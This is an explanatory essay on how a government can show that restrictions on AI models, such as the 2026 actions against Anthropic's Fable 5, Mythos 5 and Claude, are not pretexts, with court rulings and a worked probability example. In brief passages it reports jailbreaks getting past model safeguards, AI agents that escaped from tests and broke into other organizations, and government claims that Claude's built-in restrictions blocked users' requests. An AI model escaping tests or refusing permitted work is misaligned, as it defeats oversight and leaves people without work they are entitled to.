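# How a regulator can show that an AI safety restriction is not a pretext

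## What pretext means, and which AI restrictions are in dispute

A pretext is a stated reason for a decision that was not the real reason. When a government restricts a product on safety grounds, the company that makes it, or the government's political opponents, may suspect that the real aim is something else, such as punishing a critic or helping a better-connected rival. Such suspicions have long existed in telecommunications, medicines and merger control. They became a serious issue in artificial intelligence in 2026, when the US government began to restrict the products of individual AI companies. Here, a restriction is any government act that blocks, limits or delays the release, sale or use of an AI model. It can be as formal as a licensing order or as informal as a request to wait.

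Most of the argument concerns Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In June the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5; the department lifted the order on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism by labelling it a supply-chain risk (Huamani, 2026). The government says it will appeal. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners in late June, at the government's request.

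A government's motive is hard for outsiders to judge, even when they have a firm opinion of that government. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and severe critic of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's record and secrecy "leave little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt." But it also concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done much the same.

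### Pretext and what people mistake for it

Whether a restriction is pretextual depends on why the official ordered it, so a restriction can be pretextual even if the model is dangerous, provided the official did not care about the danger. A government that loses a case over pretext may still be free to reach the same result honestly. MeriTalk reported that the judge in the Pentagon case left the department free to choose another AI vendor by lawful means.

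Suppose a ministry suspends an AI model and announces that the model helps people break into computers. The announcement is a pretext if the minister ordered the suspension because the company's chief executive had attacked him in a speech, and the staff then went looking for a safety finding. It is an honest error if the minister bears no grudge and acted on the finding, but the finding was false. For example, the testers may have credited the model with discovering a software flaw without noticing that the answer was in the files they had given it. The suspension is excess caution if the testers read the result correctly and the minister is sincerely concerned about the risk but gives it too much weight. He might suspend the model over a risk that most specialists would accept, because he would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay.

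A second test can correct an error, and an argument about thresholds can correct excess caution. Neither does much against a pretext, because an official who wants the restriction for other reasons can look for another finding to support it.

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, or the strongest firms in it. For example, a testing office might recruit nearly all its staff from the three largest developers and then require tests that cost tens of millions of dollars, which no small competitor can afford. The staff may sincerely believe that the tests are necessary. Capture of this kind usually works through general rules and shared assumptions, so an investigator looking for a lie may find none.

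Selective enforcement means applying a valid rule to some violators and not to others like them. For example, six developers might file their incident reports late, and the agency might fine only the one that is suing the government. The stated reason is true, because the report was late, but it doesn't explain why the agency fined only that company. The company cannot defend itself by disputing the violation. It needs to know how the agency treated the other five, and the agency usually holds that information.

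An official may have mixed motives, believing that a model is dangerous and also disliking the people who made it. Many real disputes are probably closer to this than to cases where the safety reason is invented. A useful question is whether the regulator would have made the same decision about a favored company with the same test results. If so, the dislike did not change the outcome; if not, the safety reason was real but not enough to produce the decision by itself. Nobody can observe that hypothetical decision, so outsiders have to infer it from how the regulator treats comparable models, meaning those close enough in capability and availability that one safety rule should treat them alike.

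### Favoritism by leniency

Favoritism is treating one company better or worse than a comparable one for reasons unrelated to safety. It includes leniency toward a friend as well as harshness toward an enemy. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of both, in which a president restricts one company's newest model and lets a competitor release its own, perhaps one in which he or his family has invested. In another of its hypothetical examples, the government accepts the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to the latest models before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee.

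Leniency is harder to detect than severity. A restricted company receives an order and has good reason to publish its complaint and go to court. A company that escapes a restriction receives no order and does not complain, so a journalist or judge has no document to start from. The evidence of leniency is an omission, such as a test that nobody ran or a result that nobody acted on.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes "a cloud of suspicion" that senior officials choose favorites on personal and political grounds. It also quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the June order "baffling." He noted that the same administration had been willing to loosen export controls on advanced chips for China while it cut off close allies from Anthropic's models. This comparison is weaker evidence of pretext than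 it may appear, because chips and models fall under different policies with different advocates inside the government, and an undecided administration would produce the same inconsistency as one with a grudge.

### Models, tests and jailbreaks

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a model can lose that status as newer ones surpass it. The Center for American Progress counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, and says Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models.

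Regulators learn about a model mostly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or how well its protections hold. For example, an evaluator might give the model a collection of software and count the security flaws it finds without help. In the United States, the main civilian tester is a center in the Commerce Department, known until autumn 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI allow it to test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term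 for AI in general and does not imply a machine cleverer than people.

Developers use safeguards to stop their models from giving dangerous help. Some are refusals that the model learns in training, and others are separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which draw out some forbidden information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company suspects that no developer can at present make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects that someone will eventually find universal ones too.

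If that is right, a jailbreak alone cannot justify a restriction, or it would justify restricting every model on the market. The regulator also has to know the model's uplift, meaning the dangerous capability it adds beyond what other tools already offer. The June dispute was about uplift. The government cited national security, and by Anthropic's account officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. A regulator acting in good faith and one acting on a pretext could both cite the same jailbreak, but they are more likely to differ on uplift, since measuring it means testing competitors' models too.

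### Who can restrict a model

Several authorities could restrict a frontier model as of early December 2026, under laws that mostly predate such models.

Export control is the most abrupt of the American powers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that it now needs a license to export something, and it used such a letter for the June order. It is doubtful that answering a foreigner's prompt over the internet is an export because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the user never receives the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

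Procurement law governs the government's own purchases. According to Lawfare, two statutes allow agencies to declare a vendor a supply-chain risk, which lets them exclude it from Defense Department contracts, or potentially all federal contracts, and limit its role as a supplier to other contractors. The public can still buy the product, though government contractors may hesitate to.

The federal review of new models is officially voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered," and developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Critics doubt the disclaimer, partly because the June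 action against Anthropic came ten days after the president signed the order, and the administration had still not published the detailed framework in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Six companies have since signed a separate White House accord and agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

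State laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Both laws could be threatened by a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump sought to curb the states' power to regulate AI.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over the most advanced models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Oddly, the European Commission's *Article 93* sets a lower threshold for a recall, which need only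 be "necessary and appropriate," than for measures to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission may call for only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern." The Commission has not yet used the stronger powers against the American companies. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents that escaped from tests and broke into other organizations, and that formal investigations could open within weeks.

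### Three audiences

People who doubt a stated reason need different kinds of evidence. The restricted company knows its own model well but may not know the government's reasons in full. Anthropic complained in June that the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Officials have a legitimate reason to withhold details, because a full description of a working jailbreak would let others reproduce it. A company also has a financial interest in calling any restriction a pretext, so others should give its protests little weight until someone has checked them.

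Expert skeptics, such as security researchers, lawyers and legislative committee staff, can judge technical evidence if they get to see it, and they do not want to take an institution's word. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence," and expert skeptics hold regulators to the same standard. Some of what they ask for is basic. Tech Policy Press proposes to judge the federal framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer a handful of questions about it, beginning with what makes a model "covered."

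Most citizens who distrust the current government will never read an evaluation, and an official's assurance that the evidence is sound may make them more suspicious. Who distrusts the government changes with elections, because a voter who accepts one president's safety orders may see the next president's as a vendetta. A regulator that wants its decisions to survive a change of government has to satisfy distrustful citizens on both political sides.

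So a procedure that reassures one of these audiences may not reassure another. A secret briefing might satisfy the company's engineers without reassuring the public. A published expiry date for an order is useful to every citizen, but it doesn't help an engineer judge whether the test was any good. A regulator therefore needs to consider what each audience can check with a given procedure without having to trust the regulator first.

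## When a procedure counts as evidence of good faith

An official's account of his motive is weak evidence when people doubt his honesty. Outsiders do better to apply the counterfactual test and consider whether he would have treated a favored company the same way. American courts use a version of this test in retaliation cases. A journalist or a rival developer can use it too, by looking for facts that would probably be different if he would have treated the favored company better.

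### The counterfactual test and the June order

The easiest facts to find are how the government treated other companies' models. Frazier (2026) made this comparison in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the day after Anthropic received the June order. Frazier reasoned that if the administration thought such restrictions lawful and necessary, it should also have been sending letters to the other developers that offered models with advanced cyber abilities. The EFF, a digital-rights group that has supported Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, made the same comparison and noted that similar models faced only a voluntary testing scheme, but it left open whether the order was a punishment or "simply a misguided security measure."

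Brown reports in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the order was meant to keep people from getting a "cyber weapon" and had nothing to do with the earlier quarrel. Brown was unconvinced, partly because the order barred citizens of allied countries but left Americans free to use the model. However, the government was using export-control law, which concerns foreigners, so the order's odd scope may come from that law rather than from a grudge.

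The unequal treatment of the companies is also ambiguous. It could reflect a grudge against Anthropic, but it could also reflect haste, because the government was reacting to an urgent report from Amazon about an Anthropic model. An impartial official might well have started with that model too. The government's next steps are more informative, since an honest regulator would be expected to examine rival models within weeks. The government did ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 later that month, which counts somewhat in its favor, but a request to delay a launch is much milder than an order that took a product away from all its users.

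A single comparison rarely settles whether a restriction is a pretext. Each fact should change an outsider's estimate, and it helps to state by how much.

### Weighing a procedure

A procedure is evidence of good faith only if an honest regulator is likelier to follow it than a dishonest one. Both kinds hold press conferences, so a press conference tells outsiders nothing. The rule for updating an estimate comes from probability theory:

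posterior odds of honesty = prior odds of honesty × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the regulator is honest, as a reader judged them before learning about the procedure, and the posterior odds are what the reader should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance that an honest regulator would follow the procedure, divided by the chance that a regulator acting on a pretext would. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Odds of 1 to 4 are the same as a probability of 20%.

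Suppose a reader who distrusts the government thinks there is a 20% chance that it acted honestly. Suppose also that the regulator published its criteria in advance, ran the same tests on all comparable models, and sent its finding to an independent evaluator, who agreed with it. The 20% figure is invented for this example.

| What the reader learns | Chance if honest | Chance if pretext | Likelihood ratio | Odds of honesty | Probability of honesty |
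|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Criteria published in advance | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.375 to 1 | 27% |
| Same tests for all comparable models | 75% | 15% | 5 | 1.875 to 1 | 65% |
| Independent evaluator agrees | 80% | 20% | 4 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |

Advance criteria get a low ratio because an official with a target in mind can draft criteria to fit it, or make them vague enough to fit anyone. Uniform tests get a high ratio because they might show that a favored company's model is just as dangerous. The evaluator's agreement shows that the finding is true, but an official can use a true finding as a pretext. If every model on the market has the same flaw, an honest evaluator who tests only the restricted one will confirm the flaw and miss the selective enforcement. The agreement's ratio of 4 makes sense only because the regulator has also tested the rivals.

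Multiplying the three ratios assumes that each step adds independent evidence. That assumption fails if one official writes the criteria, runs the tests and appoints the evaluator, because an official prepared to fake one step could probably fake the other two. A cautious reader would then count only the strongest procedure. For the same three steps, the odds become 1/4 × 5, or 1.25 to 1, and the probability is 56% instead of 88%.

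Skipping a procedure is also evidence. With the invented figures above, honest regulators skip uniform tests 25% of the time and dishonest ones 85% of the time, so the omission has a likelihood ratio of about 0.3 and lowers the reader's estimate of good faith from 20% to 7%. In a real emergency, however, few regulators have time to test every rival model. If 10% of honest regulators and 5% of dishonest ones would manage it within a day, the omission only lowers the estimate from 20% to 19%. The absence of uniform tests on the day of the June order is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, but their absence a month later would be much stronger.

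The starting point also matters. A bitter opponent who begins at 2% would reach only 38% after all three steps, and so would still think that the regulator probably lied. Experiments would have to test whether real citizens revise their opinions in anything like this way.

### Costly signals and tied hands

If a procedure's likelihood ratio is well above 1, something must make dishonest officials less likely to follow it. Usually, they have more to lose by following it than honest officials do. Economists call an action a costly signal when it is worth taking for people who have some quality but not for people who lack it. A 300-page safety report takes the same staff hours whatever the motive, so its length proves little. An honest regulator loses very little by requiring the president's friends to take the same test as everyone else, but a crony who wants to favor them loses a great deal.

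The expense an agency is willing to bear shows how much it wants something, but not why. An official with a grudge may be willing to spend a lot on it. *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* (Asimow 1994), a critique of this kind of theory, reports that the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins favored penalties for agencies that lie to the legislature, and outside verifiers where possible. They also thought high costs were useful in themselves because they give legislators information about an agency's preferences. Asimow himself worried that people who took the theory seriously would keep adding procedures, each with its own expense and delay, and he urged them not to.

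Some procedures go further than signaling and take options away from the official. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) explain that a ruler can make promises believable either by building a record of keeping them or by accepting rules that leave no room to break them. They thought a record was rarely enough, because a ruler whose survival is at stake cares little about his future reputation. A regulator's history of fair decisions would have the same weakness, because the regulator's superiors may stop caring about it in the last weeks of an election campaign.

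"Constitutions and Commitment" (North and Weingast, 1989) uses English government borrowing as its evidence. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year, and his lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s and 3% by the 1730s. People were lending far more money at far lower rates, which suggests they believed the government would keep to the terms of its loans.

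Historians disagree about how much of this the new constitution caused. Cox's *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* raises the possibility that the settlement summarized changes that had already happened. Either way, once several people who don't answer to each other can each block a decision, the ruler's private motive matters less, because he can't act on it alone. An evaluator whom the minister can't dismiss plays a similar role to a judge whom the king can't dismiss.

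In the English case, King William accepted limits partly because he got money for a war in return. A president gains much less by making his AI decisions believable to people who would never vote for him. Pressure to limit the regulator's discretion is more likely to come from a legislature, or from an administration that fears what its successor will do with the same powers.

The literature on agencies starts from that legislature's point of view. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) asked how elected politicians can make sure that unelected officials carry out their intentions. Their answer, developed in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), was that procedures provide much of this control. Under formal rulemaking, an American agency has to announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a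 hearing with cross-examination, and produce a record explaining why it rejected the alternatives. These steps stop the agency from presenting politicians with a decision it has already made. They also let affected groups raise a "fire alarm," so legislators don't need to watch the agency constantly.

This theory gives outsiders reason for both trust and suspicion. McCubbins and his colleagues thought that the coalition behind a law would also use procedure to "stack the deck" for its own supporters. If they are right, a regulator that follows every step may be faithfully carrying out a deal that favors those supporters. For instance, a law on frontier models could give the largest developers seats on the committee that writes the tests.

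The evidence for deck-stacking is mixed. Balla, in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied comments on a reform of the fees Medicare pays doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to help, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Woods surveyed state officials, who reported less influence by elected politicians on rules for which agencies had to carry out analyses such as cost–benefit tests. This suggests that procedure may limit political interference, but the survey measured officials' perceptions and can't show that the requirements caused the difference.

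### The argument against granting the power at all

Several writers, many of them at the Cato Institute, think it is a mistake to look for trustworthy procedures, because officials given any power to approve AI models will use it against companies they dislike. They conclude that nobody should have that power. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, warns that letting an agency decide when a model is safe enough would probably lead to capture, politicization and legal uncertainty, because there is no agreed threshold for "safe enough" and officials would have to use their judgment. That is true at present, but how much judgment they would need depends on the law. A law that listed a few catastrophic harms and specified how to test for them would leave much less room for judgment than one about safety in general.

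The Cato Institute's *When FDA Becomes Political, Patients' Autonomy Suffers* (2025) describes political pressure on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. After the agency angered anti-abortion politicians by approving a second generic version of the abortion pill mifepristone, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, ordered a new review of the drug's safety. The article also blames politics for the 14 years and the court order it took before women could buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription.

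These cases show that politics can influence a scientific regulator, but they don't quite show that a regulator can be used to punish a company for criticizing the government, which is what the argument needs. The dispute over mifepristone was about a product that some politicians oppose, whoever makes it. The FDA also approved the generic despite the pressure, and its spokesperson explained that the law required it to approve an identical copy. The pressure then moved to a review where the secretary had more discretion. An earlier Cato article, *FDA Needs More Accountability, Not More Independence*, called political meddling at the agency "extremely rare" and gave much of the credit to civil-service protection, which covered more than 99.9% of its staff. It attributed the agency's long delays to excess caution, because regulators get the blame for approving a harmful drug and hardly any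 for holding up a good one. Such caution would slow down the government's friends and enemies alike.

The next premise is that companies would lose too much money by resisting. The James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, notes that a government can extract concessions from a developer that needs its approval to earn revenue. This seems right, and it is probably a bigger problem for AI than for medicines. Development cycles are often only months long, as the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) points out, so a company could win its appeal after its model was out of date. Londoño adds that AI models produce speech, which gives politicians an extra motive to interfere with them.

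Even if all of this is right, it shows only that officials could abuse an approval power, and that some eventually would. To reject the power for that reason, one must also assume that companies are safer without an approval law. The events of 2026 are evidence against that assumption. In May, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the administration had no authority to require vetting of frontier models. Officials instead used export controls and a supply-chain label against Anthropic, and made an informal request to OpenAI.

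The informal route is open to people seeking favors too. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how a few calls on the eve of signing stopped an earlier version of the president's executive order on new models, which disclaimed any mandatory authority. Londoño largely accepts the point about informal power. He calls the present arrangement "a licensing system in disguise," says its informality makes it worse than formal licensing, and asks Congress to set limits by statute. Similarly, North and Weingast found that in Stuart England, taking particular powers away from the Crown had not been enough to stop the abuses.

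Brown thinks it "naive" to expect Congress to find a neutral way of directing such a power. She has a point, because an approval law that left export controls and supply-chain designations as they are would give a vindictive official one more tool. Appealing to Congress works only if the new procedure replaces the informal ones, or at least makes using them conspicuous and hard to defend in court. For example, a statute could allow the government to restrict a released model on safety grounds only through the published procedure, with a short exception for emergencies. An official who used another tool would then give outsiders evidence about his motive.

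### Whether an official can imitate every step

A skeptic can still object that a determined official would go through every step of the procedure with the outcome already decided. This objection is serious because even a few skilled impostors would greatly weaken the evidence. In the invented example, an honest regulator completes all three steps 36% of the time, and an ordinary dishonest one does so 1.2% of the time. If one dishonest regulator in ten is a perfect imitator who always completes all three, the combined likelihood ratio drops from 30 to about 3, and the reader's confidence that the regulator is honest should fall from 88% to 45%.

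But some steps are harder to imitate perfectly than others. If the imitator has no say in choosing the evaluator, and the evaluator agrees with him only one time in five, the reader's estimate recovers to about 75%. Giving someone else a veto is useful because the official's success then depends on a person he can't control, even though the veto doesn't make the official more honest.

Uniform tests are also hard to use as a pretext because an official who wants to punish one company has to run the same published tests on its rivals. If only the target fails, he can restrict it, but an honest regulator would do the same. If a favored company also fails, he has to restrict that company too or publicly spare it. If the target passes, he has no grounds to act. The more faithfully he follows the procedure, the closer his decisions come to those of an official with no grudge.

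He can still choose a test on which he knows the target does badly, so 1.5 understates the value of advance criteria when they are used alongside uniform tests. He can also choose a harsher remedy for the target than for a friend with the same score, unless the criteria specify the remedy for each result.

Favoring a friend through leniency is easier than restricting a rival on a pretext, because the official may not have to fake a proper procedure. If testing begins only when someone decides to open a file, he can protect his friend by never opening one. The remedy is to start tests automatically for every release above a published level of capability, so that outsiders can notice if a model goes untested in breach of the rule.

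## How courts tell a pretext from a real reason

American judges have long experience of deciding whether an official's stated reason was the real one. Unlike journalists and rival companies, they can order the government to produce its documents. The legal test they apply depends on the wrong that the company alleges.

### The legal tests

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 allows courts to set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious." The Supreme Court applied this test in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), after the Reagan administration scrapped a rule that cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The administration argued that drivers would detach the belts, but the Court ruled against it because the agency had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The Court also said that an agency fails the test if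 it relies on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider, or if its explanation contradicts its own evidence. Courts applying this test judge the quality of the agency's reasoning, so an insincere official can pass it with a good explanation.

In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision by Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Commerce Department papers showed that he had wanted the question from the start of his tenure and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. The Court accepted that the evidence could have justified the question, but by five votes to four it sent the decision back to the department because it found the voting-rights reason contrived.

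Retaliation cases use the counterfactual test. In Mt. Healthy v. Doyle (1977), an Ohio school board had declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a staff dress code and had also made obscene gestures at two students. The Supreme Court required the teacher to show that his speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. If he did, the board had to show that it would have let him go anyway. Without the second step, a bad employee could protect his job by criticizing his employer. Hartman v. Moore (2006) kept this rule but added a requirement for claims of retaliatory prosecution. The plaintiff must also prove that the government had no probable cause, so a well-founded charge usually defeats the claim even if officials bore him a grudge.

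Claims of selective prosecution face an even higher bar. In United States v. Armstrong (1996), black defendants charged with crack cocaine offenses in Los Angeles asked to see the prosecutors' files. The Supreme Court refused because they had not identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't. Similarly, a company that complains of selective enforcement can't get the regulator's files on its rivals until it has produced some support for its claim. AT&T and Time Warner ran into the same requirement in 2018 when they sought White House records about their merger.

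### The label and the memo

The outcome of Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's supply-chain label depended on most of these tests. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on August 27, 2026, and gave her reasons in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. She decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

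Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets by itself. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. He also discussed both subjects in an essay in January and in a newspaper interview, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

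On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government. Or he might obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

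The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY." About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the label. He accused the company of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." He called the decision final, although the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

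Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic insisted on terms that went beyond the law and wanted an approval role in operations. He also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Anthropic did not see this reasoning until after it had sued.

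### What Judge Lin decided

Judge Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The president and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology when they announced the penalties, and Michael had listed its hostility in the press as a reason to distrust it. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same penalties, not just that it could have, if Anthropic had refused in private. The judge found that it had not shown this, partly because the two restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised the product. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

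Judge Lin's due process holding concerned notice. The Constitution generally entitles a company to hear the case against it, and to reply, before the government takes away something the law protects. Damage to its reputation counts only if the company also loses a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. The government may act first in an emergency, but she saw none here because the Pentagon controlled when it would install any new version of Claude. She also saw no need for secrecy, because the government later filed its entire record on the public docket.

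A reply would have mattered, because the memo's main claim was wrong. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government did not contradict this. It dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might hide a flaw in a future version.

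The judge also found that the label violated the statute Hegseth had cited. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Judge Lin read it as a law about covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and saw no connection between such acts and a company arguing openly about its contract. The Pentagon conceded that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

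The government won on some points. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no action, or no final action, to carry out his order.

### The signs of pretext

Courts normally review an agency's decision on the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. A judge may consider other material if there is evidence of bad faith, and Judge Lin found enough such evidence in the record to admit one of Michael's emails. She relied on seven signs of pretext in her ruling, most of which have a possible innocent explanation.

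| Sign | What the judge found | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Hegseth announced the label on a Friday, and Michael wrote the analysis the following Monday | Officials sometimes have to act first and write later |
| Shifting reasons | On March 17 Michael warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation; by March 24 he wrote only about future updates | He had learned how the technology works |
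| Skipped steps | Hegseth's six identical letters to Congress lacked the required discussion of milder measures | Haste |
| A risk assessor who was also the negotiator | Pentagon rules assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it | The Pentagon says it had moved AI assessments to his office in a reorganization |
| No difference from other vendors' models | The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model | Only Anthropic had refused the contract terms |
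| Penalties wider than the risk | The bans covered agencies with no security role and contractors' unrelated business | The government says Hegseth did not mean his post literally |
| Continued dealing | The day after the label, Michael emailed that a deal was "very close"; other officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model | The government still wanted the product on better terms |

The seven are not all independent evidence. Haste alone would explain the late memo, the inadequate letters and perhaps the choice of author. But haste is hard to accept as an excuse, because the government planned to keep the suspect software for another six months, and an official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to do that.

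The most damaging sign of pretext is probably the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than its rivals. Judge Lin said the only remaining difference was "trust," and the government's evidence of distrust was mostly Anthropic's own statements. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

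### The government's case and the ruling in Washington

The government argued that predicting supply-chain risks is the military's job and that judges should defer to it. Its lawyers said that the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic because the company had questioned a military operation and insisted on limits on the use of its product. They pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements, which would be odd if the statements were what had angered it. Judge Lin accepted that the government has a right to choose its vendors.

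These arguments succeeded in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, which directly hears challenges under a 2018 statute that the Pentagon had also relied on. In April, that court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

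On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law is broader than the one before Judge Lin because it covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person," not only an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears. He noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The main example in Judge Lin's record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Katsas added that the argument over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority also rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic and then given it a fair chance to contest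 the decision.

Katsas conceded that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy, but he found that it had not caused the exclusion. His reasoning, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), rests on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a large contract. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks collapsed. Katsas thought that Hegseth's insults did little to show whether his decision was lawful and that "the nub of this dispute was contractual."

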